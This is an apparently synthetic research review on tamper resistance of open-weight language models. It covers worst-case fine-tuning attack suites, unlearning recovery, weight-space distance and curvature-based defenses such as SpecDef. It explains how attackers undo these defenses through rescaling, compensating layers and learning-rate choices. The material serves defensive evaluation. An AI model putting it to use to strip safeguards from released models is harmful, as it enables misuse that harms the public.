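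For each model and fine-tuning attack, the search tries 40 settings, using early results to choose later ones. It varies the learning rate over a thousandfold range, the number of steps from 16 to 1,024, the learning-rate schedule and the prompt format. Changing several of these had overturned earlier verdicts, though the search doesn't vary the random seed. If every search ran in full, the eight fine-tuning attacks would have required 6,720 runs.

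The search optimizes only for harmfulness, and Hossain and colleagues apply their limit on lost general ability afterwards. The search can therefore use many of its 40 tries on models that exceed the limit, and may miss a more harmful model that satisfies it.

Even so, the worst case exceeded 0.74 on StrongREJECT for all 21 models. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Among the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR lowered the worst case the most, by 0.12, but it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses of their own choosing to three models, and none of the defenses resisted the full suite of attacks while preserving general ability.

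Some defenses helped against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 steps and to data in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. After a search for better settings, a defense called Booster cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. At full strength, the same type of attack brought every tuned model to at least 0.82. Booster might therefore protect someone who fine-tunes on a dataset with a few harmful examples, but it wouldn't stop someone who wanted a harmful model.

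All the suite's fine-tuning attacks use 1,350 examples and the same optimizer. In a side experiment, a wider choice of optimizers didn't help the attacker, but increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70. So a worst case found with one dataset can understate what an attacker with more data could do.

Comparisons are also fair only within one suite. Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and 0.76 with a smaller model trained for judging. *A Few Steps Further* used the smaller judge with different prompts, so its 0.528 for Llama-3.1 is not comparable with TamperBench's headline figures, although both are StrongREJECT scores.

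Only the first attacker has to do all 40 runs. Once somebody publishes the best setting, the next attacker may need only one, so the compute required can fall even though the released model hasn't changed.

### What evaluators should cover

In recent work on risk management, Tse and colleagues call for worst-case analysis to cover not only fine-tuning but also steering, model editing, pruning, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), distillation, merging and the insertion of backdoors. They also want auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states, and developers to retest whenever the training data, training methods, architecture or tools change materially. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) and *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* report that attacks involving no training defeat some safeguards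 designed to survive fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls resistance to fine-tuning alone an incomplete notion of tamper resistance.

Tse and colleagues also describe simulated tampering as giving "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behavior. That may be a fair working assumption about people who can only write prompts. For people who can change the weights, simulated tampering gives a lower bound, because an attack that produces a harmfulness score of 0.8 shows that the worst case is at least 0.8.

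Current practice is far from this standard. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before release. They say that no toolkit covers every kind of tampering, that testing every attack would take too many resources, and that nobody yet knows which attacks are redundant. They also note that defenders often claim to resist training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps. Part of that gap may only reflect the difference between steps and examples. But outside tests have overturned the original claims so often that a defender's own results deserve less trust.

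### Attacks nobody has tried

Suppose a release survives everything in a suite. A simple calculation shows how little this proves, even about attacks of the same kind. Let an evaluator draw $n$ settings at random from some range, and let all of them fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, the share $p$ of settings that work could still be as high as the solution of

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

For $n=40$, that is about 7%. The left side is also the chance that an attacker who draws $n$ settings independently will fail every time. After forty failures, there could still be a 95% chance that a new attacker would break the release within forty tries. To bring that probability down to 5%, the evaluator would need about 58 failures for every try the attacker makes, or some 2,300 for an attacker who makes forty. A guided search like TamperBench's is more efficient than random draws, but the attacker can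 use one too.

The calculation also applies only to the range of attacks from which the evaluator sampled. However many of those attacks fail, their failure puts no bound on the resources that a new kind of attack would need. SpecDef, the defense that Rosati and colleagues propose, kept the model below 60% at every learning rate in their grid, but they also prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo any defense of its class.

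Failed attempts to break a safeguard can still be good evidence of its resistance when the people trying were skilled, understood the safeguard, and had a reason to succeed. Such evidence is hard to quantify, though, and a suite of attacks assembled before the defense existed provides little of it.

Qi and colleagues recommend that developers claim resistance only to the attacks they have specified and tested, as the makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because a burglar may not have much longer than that. But someone who has downloaded a model can work on it for years and use tools that didn't exist when the developer tested it. To rule out those attacks, a developer would need to identify some property of the weights that makes harmful models hard to reach by any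 route.

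## The case for weight-space distance

Weight-space distance is the simplest candidate for such a property. The further a safeguard moves a model's weights from those of the version that had the harmful ability, the more fine-tuning an attacker may need to undo it. A developer can calculate this distance using only the weights, in less time than it takes to run an attack.

For two models with the same architecture and $n$ weights each, the Euclidean or $L_2$ distance is the length of the straight line between them:

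$$\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta_i-\theta'_i)^2}$$

Weight-space distance can give a lower bound on the attacker's effort, which attack runs can't provide. If no training update is longer than $s$, then $T$ updates can move the weights by at most $Ts$, so reaching a point at distance $d$ takes at least $d/s$ updates. But this bound covers only attacks whose updates stay within $s$, and the attacker chooses the step size.

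A related test examines the models that lie on the line. It mixes the two sets of weights in varying proportions $\lambda$ and measures the loss of each mixture. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define the loss barrier as

$$\mathcal{B}=\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1}\Big[L\big((1-\lambda)\theta+\lambda\theta'\big)-(1-\lambda)L(\theta)-\lambda L(\theta')\Big]$$

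Two models with similar losses are linearly mode-connected if the loss barrier between them is close to zero. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), this typically requires that the models shared their early training or that someone has rearranged one model's neurons to match the other's. An unlearned model shares all of the original's training, so a low barrier between them is unsurprising, but a high one suggests that unlearning moved the model to a quite different part of weight space.

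### Forgotten images that came back

The main evidence for the distance view comes from image classifiers. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) chose them for *From Dormant to Deleted* because an unlearned model should be compared with one that never saw the forgotten data, and training that second model is practical for a small classifier. Their main model, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and on CIFAR-100, which has the same number in a hundred classes.

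In the central experiment, they tried to make the CIFAR-10 model forget 500 of its 5,000 airplane pictures. A model can recognize a typical airplane it has never seen. A model retrained without 500 typical pictures therefore still classified them almost perfectly, so an attack had nothing to restore. The same was true of 500 random pictures. They therefore concentrated on atypical pictures, which a model gets right mainly if it has trained on them. A model retrained from scratch without these got slightly under half of them right.

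The attacker fine-tuned each unlearned model for ten passes over the retained pictures, plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten ones. Siddiqui and colleagues then measured accuracy on forgotten pictures that the attack had not used. Three unlearning methods had lowered this accuracy to around 50%: SCRUB, which pushes the model's outputs on the forgotten data away from the original model's; Circuit Breakers, which does much the same to internal activations; and Random Relabeling, which trains on random labels. Fine-tuning on the retained pictures alone raised accuracy back to nearly 100% for all three, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%.

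The retrained model improved a little when the attacker also had 10 or 100 forgotten airplanes. When the forgotten pictures came from all ten classes, it didn't improve even if the attacker had some of them, but many of the unlearned models still recovered almost completely. Adding TAR to three other methods gave no further resistance.

Even when the attacker in this experiment used none of the forgotten examples, they still had all 49,500 retained training pictures. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced these pictures with test pictures the model had never seen, the recovery was somewhat weaker, especially with few or no forgotten examples. Someone attacking a language model will often not have the developer's training data.

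Siddiqui and colleagues then measured how far each method had moved the weights. The methods that failed completely had moved them only a little. Two methods that resisted better, Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse, had moved them further. Catastrophic Forgetting continues training on the retained pictures while shrinking the weights, and L1 Sparse shrinks them in a way that favors zeros. Linear connectivity showed a similar pattern. The original model had no barrier between it and the model unlearned with SCRUB, but it had one between it and the retrained, Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse models. Siddiqui and colleagues judged distance a more reliable predictor than linear connectivity. They drew these conclusions from plots covering about a dozen methods, without calculating a correlation.

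Research on quantization offers some indirect support, since quantizing an unlearned language model can restore knowledge that unlearning had apparently removed. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest this happens because unlearning changes each weight so little that rounding can return it to its old value. They didn't see this effect in their own image models.

### Pushing the weights away on purpose

If distance protects a model, a developer can try to increase it. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed three ways to do this. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retained pictures. With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the model by about $0.02\times\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000}\approx 66$. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retained pictures with an extra term that rewards distance from the original model. Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning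 (CBFT) tries to create a barrier by raising the loss at the midpoint between the original model and the current one.

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on the retained pictures raised the Weight Distortion model's accuracy on the forgotten ones from 46% to only 59%, compared with a rise from 42% to 66% for Catastrophic Forgetting. Weight Distortion was also much faster. After one pass of unlearning, its accuracy on the forgotten pictures reached only 61% when attacked, whereas Catastrophic Forgetting's was still 100% before any attack. CBFT produced a larger barrier than the other methods but moved the weights relatively little, and it resisted less well than the other two new methods, although it resisted well on CIFAR-100.

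In general, the most resistant methods had the lowest test accuracy. The Weight Distortion model classified 86.0% of test pictures correctly, compared with 93.8% for a model that one pass of Catastrophic Forgetting had barely changed, so its error rate was more than twice as high. The attack then raised the Weight Distortion model's accuracy to 89.6%, leaving the attacker with a more accurate classifier than the one released.

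Weight Dist Reg failed on ResNet-34, which has about twice as many weights as the smaller model, when Siddiqui and colleagues reused the smaller model's settings. They suspect that those settings were wrong for the larger model. On Imagenette, a set of larger pictures, rewarding distance did not make the model forget. Before any attack, the Weight Dist Reg model still recognized 84% of the pictures it was supposed to forget, compared with 68% for the retrained model.

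Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg move the model's weights and train it only on data that leaves out the forgotten pictures, which amounts to partially retraining it from scratch. Their resistance may therefore come from how much of the old model they destroyed and rebuilt, with the distance only a by-product. An experiment that compares methods at their usual settings can't show whether the distance or the rebuilding causes the resistance.

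### What lies between the models

In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) extended the connectivity tests to language models. They tested models at evenly spaced points on the line from an original model to its unlearned version. Models along much of the line could behave almost like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only in particular regions. Word-for-word recall of the forgotten texts fell before knowledge of their content did.

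This is awkward for the distance view. If most of the forgetting happens on the last tenth of the line from the original model to the release, then a model that still has the knowledge is only a tenth as far from the release as the original is. The distance to the original would then be ten times as far as the attacker needs to move the weights.

Cheng and Amiri also tested the lines between unlearned models and models retrained without the forgotten data. When measured on forgetting, most methods had no smooth connection to retraining, even when the models at both ends were about equally useful. The exception was NPO, a method that trains a model to treat the forgotten answers as bad ones. Models with similar scores can evidently work differently inside. Connected models can also differ in some respects. Along one curve between two models unlearned with RMU (which scrambles activations on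 the forgotten texts), forgetting and retention barely changed, but a measure of privacy leakage swung across almost its entire range, from −100 to +100.

Cheng and Amiri also averaged the weights of several models along such a curve. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, the averaged model resisted fine-tuning on Wikipedia text much better than a model unlearned with NPO alone. They attribute the improvement to a flatter loss around the averaged weights. Greater distance from the original model is not an obvious explanation, because an average can't be farther from the original than the farthest of the models averaged.

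### Far from the original, close to harm

All these studies measure distance to the original model, which is only one of the harmful models. A small distance is a useful warning, but a large one doesn't show that every harmful model is far away. Models trained from scratch on filtered data have no harmful original to measure against.

Distance can also grow without any change in what the model does. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) pointed this out for networks with rectified units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the input to such a unit by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$. So if we multiply the weights of one layer by $\alpha$ and divide those of the next by $\alpha$, the network computes the same function. The paper used this to criticize measures of how flat the loss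 is, but it applies equally well to distance.

A network with one such unit and two weights computes $f(x)=b\max(0,ax)$. Suppose the original, harmful model is at $(a,b)=(1,1)$, where $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, and that any model computing this function is harmful. The developer weakens the output by releasing $(1,\,0.8)$, which is 0.2 from the original. The harmful point nearest to the released model is at about $(1.09,\,0.91)$, roughly 0.15 away.

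If the developer now rescales the release with $\alpha=100$, it becomes $(100,\,0.008)$. Its outputs are unchanged, but it is now about 99 from the original, nearly five hundred times as far as before. An attacker can undo the rescaling with one multiplication and one division, or just change $b$ from 0.008 to 0.01, a distance of 0.002. The result is harmful because $100\times0.01=1$. The rescaling makes the release look far safer when measured by distance to the original, but it brings the nearest harmful model more than seventy times closer.

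Theus and colleagues list several similar changes for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. One can reorder the neurons in a feed-forward layer and adjust the neighboring weights to match. If the model uses a common kind of normalization, one can also rotate the vectors that pass between layers, with matching adjustments to the neighboring weights. Finally, one can multiply an attention head's value matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in its output matrix.

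To protect privacy, *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) moves unlearned models away from their originals, using changes that preserve predictions exactly or nearly so. Someone who has the weights from before and after unlearning can compare them to work out which data the developer removed. In tests on image models, moving the weights made such attacks less successful for six unlearning methods. The paper leaves the reversal of unlearning to future work. A change that preserves predictions exactly would also alter the gradients, and so the speed of training, but an attacker who recognizes the change can undo it before training.

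Even a long move that does change the function can take very little computation. Adding a known vector to eight billion weights takes eight billion additions, however long the vector is. Finding the vector takes much more computation. Gradient descent finds it in small steps, which makes long moves slow, but an attacker who already has a useful direction (from a related model, for example) can move the whole distance in one step.

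### Distance tested on language models

Llama-3-8B has roughly seven hundred times as many weights as ResNet-18, and removing dangerous knowledge is less clearly defined than forgetting 500 pictures. Some evidence from language models does support the case for distance. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method moved the weights considerably more than two common alternatives and resisted relearning better. But the three methods differ in more than how far they moved the weights.

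In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested the relationship more directly. They removed facts about invented authors from Llama-3.2 models with one billion and three billion weights, then fine-tuned the models for one pass on both the forgotten and the retained data. The score in the table, from 0 to 1, measures how much of a forgotten answer the three-billion-weight model can complete unaided. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the forgotten text, and GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retained text. Both pruning methods, including Chen and colleagues' own forget-retain pruning, set selected weights to zero.

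| Method | Distance from original | Score before attack | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.94 | 0.195 | 0.553 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.36 | 0.120 | 0.497 |
| RMU | 1.49 | 0.054 | 0.755 |
| NPO | 1.51 | 0.082 | 0.281 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 162 | 0.093 | 0.195 |
| Selective pruning | 192 | 0.187 | 0.443 |

RMU and NPO moved the model almost the same distance, but the RMU model recovered far more after the attack. Selective pruning moved the model more than a hundred times as far as NPO, but it ended with a worse score, and its score rose by 0.26 compared with 0.20 for NPO.

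Across 30 unlearned models of both sizes, the rank correlation between distance and the rise in score was −0.36. A negative correlation supports the distance view because it means models farther from the original recovered less. Without the models produced by Chen and colleagues' own method, the correlation was −0.10, and for the larger model alone it was +0.13. With only 24 models left, these figures are consistent with no relationship.

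The earlier step-size argument puts these distances in terms of training steps. AdamW normally changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate, here $10^{-5}$, so one step can move a model with 3.2 billion weights by up to $10^{-5}\times\sqrt{3.2\times10^{9}}\approx0.57$. An attacker could cover RMU's whole displacement in as few as three steps, but would need at least 340 to undo selective pruning, or 34 at a learning rate ten times higher. Distance therefore sets a minimum number of steps for this kind of attack, but the minimum is low, and the attacker can lower it further by raising the learning rate.

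Chen and colleagues also added pure noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct until its distance from the original was 404, close to the 443 produced by their pruning. Its accuracy on cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and fine-tuning then lowered it by a further 2.7 points. An evaluator who looked only at distance and the change during the attack would have called this model highly resistant, although it had never lost its cybersecurity knowledge.

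They propose replacing distance with a measure of whether the changed weights matter more for forgotten text than for retained text. This measure's correlation with the rise in score was −0.78, or −0.74 with their own method excluded. They reason that fine-tuning changes a weight only if the training text activates that weight's input, so an edit to weights that only the forgotten text activates should survive fine-tuning on other text. They acknowledge that this argument weakens when the attacker also has the forgotten text. All their attacks used a single learning rate, which is weak evidence of resistance because changing the rate has often broken other defenses.

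### Choosing a better distance

An obvious repair is to replace the distance to the original with the distance to the nearest harmful model of the same architecture:

$$d(\theta,H)=\min_{m\in H}\lVert\theta-m\rVert$$

The distance $d(\theta,H)$ to the set of harmful models does not depend on one particular model, and it would work for data filtering too. But nobody can search the whole set, so in practice this measure also depends on attack runs, where any harmful model found gives an upper limit on the distance. How the distance relates to the resources an attacker needs also depends on how common capable models are near the released weights and how easily an attacker can find one.

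The nearest-model distance still changes when the developer rescales the release. It was 0.15 for $(1,\,0.8)$ and 0.002 for $(100,\,0.008)$, although an attacker can convert either release into the other with almost no effort. Taking the smallest distance over all equivalent versions of the release does not solve this problem in the example, because the distance after rescaling by $\alpha$ is at most $0.2/\alpha$, which shrinks toward zero as $\alpha$ grows. The same happens in a larger network if the attacker can make it harmful by changing only the second layer of a pair that allows rescaling. Every such release would get a distance of zero, however hard the change was to find.

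*Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) avoids this by fixing the scale of the weights, then reordering one network's neurons to match the other's and measuring the shortest path between the two networks on a sphere. *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry* (2024) also matches the neurons before measuring, and reports both the distance and the number of swaps needed. For tamper resistance, the swaps shouldn't count, since an attacker can reorder neurons with almost no effort. Fixing the scale removes only some of the ambiguity. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out that a measure unaffected by rescaling may still vary with other changes that leave the network's function the same.

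Matching two models' weights before interpolating between them can greatly reduce the barrier. Theus and colleagues trained two small language models independently and found a barrier of 4.35 between them. It fell to 1.57 after they matched the weights, and to 0.41 after they optimized the match to reduce the loss along the line. Most of the barrier came from how each model happened to arrange its weights. Siddiqui and colleagues interpolated between models without matching them, so the barrier between their original and retrained models may partly have the same cause.

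Comparing outputs avoids the problem of equivalent weights, because two models that behave identically are at distance zero even if their weights differ. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) represents each model by the log-likelihoods it assigns to texts. This also allows comparisons between different architectures. For 36 mixtures of three related Llama-2 models, positions in weight space corresponded smoothly to positions in this output space.

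Identical behavior doesn't imply equal resistance, though. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on text in both languages until the difference was close to zero. When they fine-tuned the imitator and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps, the imitator learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model trained to imitate the oracle learned about as slowly as the oracle. The two imitators' outputs were nearly the same, so a distance based on outputs would be about the same for both, even though an attacker could teach one of them Korean much faster.

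Lee and colleagues turned this finding into a method called UNDO. It takes an unlearned model, shrinks its weights and adds noise, then trains the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. More damage gives more resistance but requires more training to repair. In their language and arithmetic experiments, UNDO at its strongest setting matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute. UNDO moves the weights a long way, as Weight Distortion does, but so did the noise added to Qwen, which removed almost nothing. UNDO starts from a model that no longer shows the unwanted ability and rebuilds the damaged parts from that model's outputs, so little in the training would restore the ability.

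## The case for slowing down training

Almost every attack described so far fine-tunes the model with a gradient optimizer, because nobody knows a more efficient general way to teach a new task to a model with billions of weights. If a developer could prove that fine-tuning a release took a thousand times as many updates, attackers who fine-tune would need a thousand times as much compute, even if a harmful model was very close to the released weights. On this view, a measure of resistance should describe the path that training takes from the released weights as well as where those weights lie.

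Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to lengthen the attacker's training path. A developer could release the model at a bad local minimum, where the loss is high but every small change to the weights raises it further. Such points seem to be rare in deep networks, finding one is computationally intractable, and random noise in the updates can move the weights out of it. A developer could also increase the distance between the released weights and the attacker's goal, but fine-tuning usually ends close to where it began, and training designed to maximize this distance has not worked. The third option is to increase the curvature of the loss.

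### Curvature and the learning rate

Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Take a model with two weights, $u$ and $v$, and the loss

$$\ell(u,v)=\tfrac12\left(10{,}000\,u^2+v^2\right)$$

Each step of gradient descent multiplies $u$ by $1-10{,}000\eta$ and $v$ by $1-\eta$. If the learning rate $\eta$ is above 0.0002, $u$ grows in magnitude with every step and the run diverges. Because both weights share a learning rate, the steep direction limits how fast $v$ can shrink. At 0.0002, $v$ shrinks by only 0.02% per step, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 11,500 steps. If the curvature were 1 in both directions, a single step with a learning rate of 1 would bring both weights to zero.

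The smoothness constant $L$ generalizes this to any number of weights. A loss is $L$-smooth if

$$\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta)-\nabla\ell(\theta')\rVert\le L\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

for every pair of points. $L$ is at least as large as the greatest curvature in any direction, and equals 10,000 in the example. The usual safe learning rate is $1/L$.

Nesterov's method, which adds momentum to gradient descent, has the best possible guarantee for convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, with no separate valleys) among methods that use only gradients. If $\theta_*$ is the best set of weights, then after $k$ steps

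$$\ell(\theta_k)-\ell(\theta_*)\le\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{(k+1)^2}$$

Solving for $k$ shows that the method comes within an error $\epsilon$ after

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}}-1$$

steps. Raising $L$ ten-thousandfold therefore multiplies the bound by about 100. For ordinary gradient descent on losses that need not be convex, Rosati and colleagues give a bound of $(L\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert/\epsilon)^2$ steps to reach a point where the gradient is no longer than $\epsilon$. The same increase in $L$ multiplies that bound by a hundred million.

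Both bounds come from proofs that an optimizer converges, so they guarantee that an attacker who takes this many steps will succeed, but they don't rule out success in far fewer. For example, with a single weight $u$, a loss of $\tfrac12\cdot10{,}000\,u^2$ and a start at $u=1$, Nesterov's bound for an error of 0.01 is about 1,413 steps, but one step of ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/10,000 reaches the minimum exactly.

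Rosati and colleagues point out that no method using only gradients can have a better convergence rate than Nesterov's. This is a worst-case bound, meaning that for any such method, some $L$-smooth convex loss takes about that long to minimize. It doesn't show that the loss an attacker minimizes when fine-tuning a particular language model is that hard, and that loss isn't convex anyway.

The same difficulty affects a method that uses slow relearning as a training objective. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure how far a model's error on the forgotten data stays above its final value, added up over the whole relearning run. For gradient descent on a convex loss, they prove that this delay is at most

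$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}\big(\ell(\theta)-\ell(\theta_*)\big)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the greatest and least curvature at the unlearned weights. Their ratio is the condition number. Their method tries to raise both factors. It increases the loss on the forgotten data and mixes fresh random numbers into the weights at every step, while continuing to train on the data the model should keep. They report that it resisted relearning better than existing methods in image classification and image generation.

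But the formula is an upper bound on the delay, and raising that bound need not lengthen the delay. Tran and Woo describe it as the worst case of a relearning attack, meaning the amount of training that ensures success, but a defender needs to know the least training that could succeed. One version of the result also assumes a strongly convex loss, which has exactly one best set of weights, whereas a network whose weights can be rescaled without changing its output has infinitely many.

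### SpecDef

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) reports an attempt to train a model for high curvature while keeping its outputs the same. Increasing the reward for curvature made the outputs worse, and the curvature never approached what rescaling the weights can produce without changing the outputs. Applying the reward only to the first layer, or to a random 10% or 50% of the weights, made no difference.

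SpecDef, which Rosati and colleagues published in February 2026, instead changes the model without changing its output. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are the stretching factors. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a number $\alpha$ and inserts layers that cancel the effect on the output.

The link to curvature comes from how layers combine. In a three-layer network, the effect of changing the first layer passes through the second before it reaches the third, so the second derivative with respect to the first and third layers contains the second layer's matrix as a factor. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the greatest curvature that is proportional to the largest singular value of such a matrix. The bound also depends on how well the stretched directions line up with those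 of the neighboring factors. It is zero if they are at right angles, which is one reason to stretch several directions in several layers.

The choice of multiplier $\alpha$ is based on the lowest learning rate at which a model still learns. If a model learns nothing below a rate of $10^{-6}$, and high curvature makes training diverge at every rate above $10^{-6}$, then no rate works. Rosati and colleagues therefore suggest starting with an $\alpha$ of about a million, though smaller values were often enough. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds. Even with $\alpha$ at a billion, scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than one point.

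They tested SpecDef on Llama-3.1-8B by stretching 25 directions in each of five randomly chosen layers. One attack retaught biology to a version of the model that had unlearned it, and another trained the ordinary version on harmful answers from the BeaverTails dataset. They stopped runs by the same rules as in their tests of earlier defenses, with a threshold of 0.60 for both attacks. They counted a run as diverged if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had doubled. The table gives average steps and final scores over three runs at two of the five learning rates.

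| Attack and learning rate | No change ($\alpha=1$) | $\alpha=1{,}000$ | $\alpha=10{,}000$ | $\alpha=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, $10^{-6}$ | 120 steps, 0.62 | 176 steps, 0.42 (some diverged) | 13 steps, 0.20 (all diverged) | 10 steps, 0.22 (all diverged) |
| Biology, $10^{-5}$ | 26 steps, 0.66 | 16 steps, 0.24 (all diverged) | 10 steps, 0.22 (all diverged) | 10 steps, 0.20 (all diverged) |
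| Harmful answers, $10^{-6}$ | 293 steps, 0.62 | 33 steps, 0.67 (some diverged) | 13 steps, 0.62 (some diverged) | 10 steps, 0.04 (all diverged) |
| Harmful answers, $10^{-5}$ | 63 steps, 0.65 | 13 steps, 0.62 (some diverged) | 10 steps, 0.27 (some diverged) | 10 steps, 0.03 (all diverged) |

With $\alpha$ at a million, every run of both attacks diverged at all five learning rates. SpecDef also resisted three curvature-aware optimizers. Muon, the most successful of the three, still had runs that didn't diverge with $\alpha$ at 10,000, but all its runs diverged at 100,000.

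Moderate settings made it faster to train the model to give the harmful answers. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the unmodified model took 293 steps to reach the threshold. With $\alpha$ at 1,000, the average score was above the threshold after 33 steps. Rosati and colleagues expected this, because the change also makes gradients larger, which speeds up training until the updates become large enough to diverge. They intend SpecDef only for high settings. The result still illustrates why a bound that rises with $L$ can't measure resistance, since the attack got faster even though the bound went up.

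The defense's successes also differ from what the theory of slow training suggests. The defended model broke within about ten steps, rather than taking a million steps to become harmful. A broken model lacks the general ability needed to belong to the harmful set, so these attacks failed. But each failed attack took only a few steps, and the attacker still has the original weights.

### The price of restoring fast training

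The theorem that a knowledgeable attacker can undo defenses like SpecDef applies to a feed-forward network with $n$ weight matrices. Let $M$ be the largest singular value among them. For any whole number $k$, an attacker can obtain an equivalent network whose largest singular value is at most

$$M^{1/k}$$

by adding no more than $(k-1)n$ linear layers. The number of layers therefore grows at most in proportion to $k$. With $M$ at a million and $k=3$, the largest singular value falls to 100. The defender can raise $M$ again, but multiplying it by a thousand only obliges the attacker to use $k=4.5$ instead of 3 to get back to 100, which in whole numbers means 5.

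A companion theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices don't greatly amplify their inputs or small changes to them. Under these conditions, a function-preserving method can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, and the attacker can then shrink their singular values as above. The proofs for transformers need further technical conditions. Rosati and colleagues conclude that any defense that works by maximizing training time is open to this attack. This conclusion goes beyond the theorems because it also relies on the paper's informal reasons for dismissing bad local minima and distance.

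A test on one defended layer of Llama-3.1-8B used a fixed learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$. The undefended model took 80 steps to pass 60% on the biology test.

| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Added layers needed | Steps to 60% after adding them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 130 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 100 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3 | 30 |

The attacker's work grew only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier. Defending every layer increased that work, because moderate singular values in many layers compound. On SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, undoing a multiplier of ten million required a network about ten times the size of the defended one. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Ten steps had been enough to remove the original model's safeguard, and at the slower speed ten steps would take 75 seconds.

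The linear estimate is only an upper bound on the work an attacker must do. Rosati and colleagues think general attacks that take much less work are unlikely, but they acknowledge that SpecDef doesn't disguise its compensating layers, so an attacker who recognizes them could undo the change more directly.

### The fastest equivalent weights

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* concerns defenses that alter curvature. In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* gave a ceiling for measures that ignore it. Suppose a certificate depends on some statistic of the release, such as how much information its outputs carry about a harmful task, and that function-preserving changes leave this statistic the same. The certificate must then give one number to all the equivalent sets of weights. To be true of every one of them, that number can't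 exceed the recovery time of the fastest:

$$b\big(s(\theta)\big)\le\inf_{g\in G}\tau\big(T_g(\theta);A\big)$$

Here $G$ is the family of function-preserving changes, and $T_g(\theta)$ is the release after change $g$. The other symbols are as in the earlier certificate. The ceiling needn't be low, and such a certificate would still be valuable if every equivalent version trained slowly.

A model with one trainable weight shows how far apart equivalent versions can be. It computes $f(x)=s\,a\,x$, where $x$ is $-1$ or $+1$, $s$ is a fixed scale factor and the attacker trains $a$, starting from zero. The attacker wants $f(x)=x$. The remaining error is $e=1-sa$, the squared loss is $\tfrac12e^2$ and its gradient with respect to $a$ is $-se$. One step of gradient descent gives

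$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\eta s e_t,\qquad e_{t+1}=1-sa_{t+1}=(1-\eta s^2)\,e_t$$

With $s=0.01$ and $\eta=1$, each step multiplies the error by 0.9999. Cutting it to a tenth takes

$$\frac{\ln 10}{-\ln 0.9999}\approx 23{,}025$$

steps. If the attacker changes $s$ to 1 while $a$ is still zero, the model outputs zero exactly as before, but the factor $1-\eta s^2$ is now zero and one step removes the whole error. A learning rate of 10,000 with the original scale would do the same, because the quantity that matters is $\eta s^2$.

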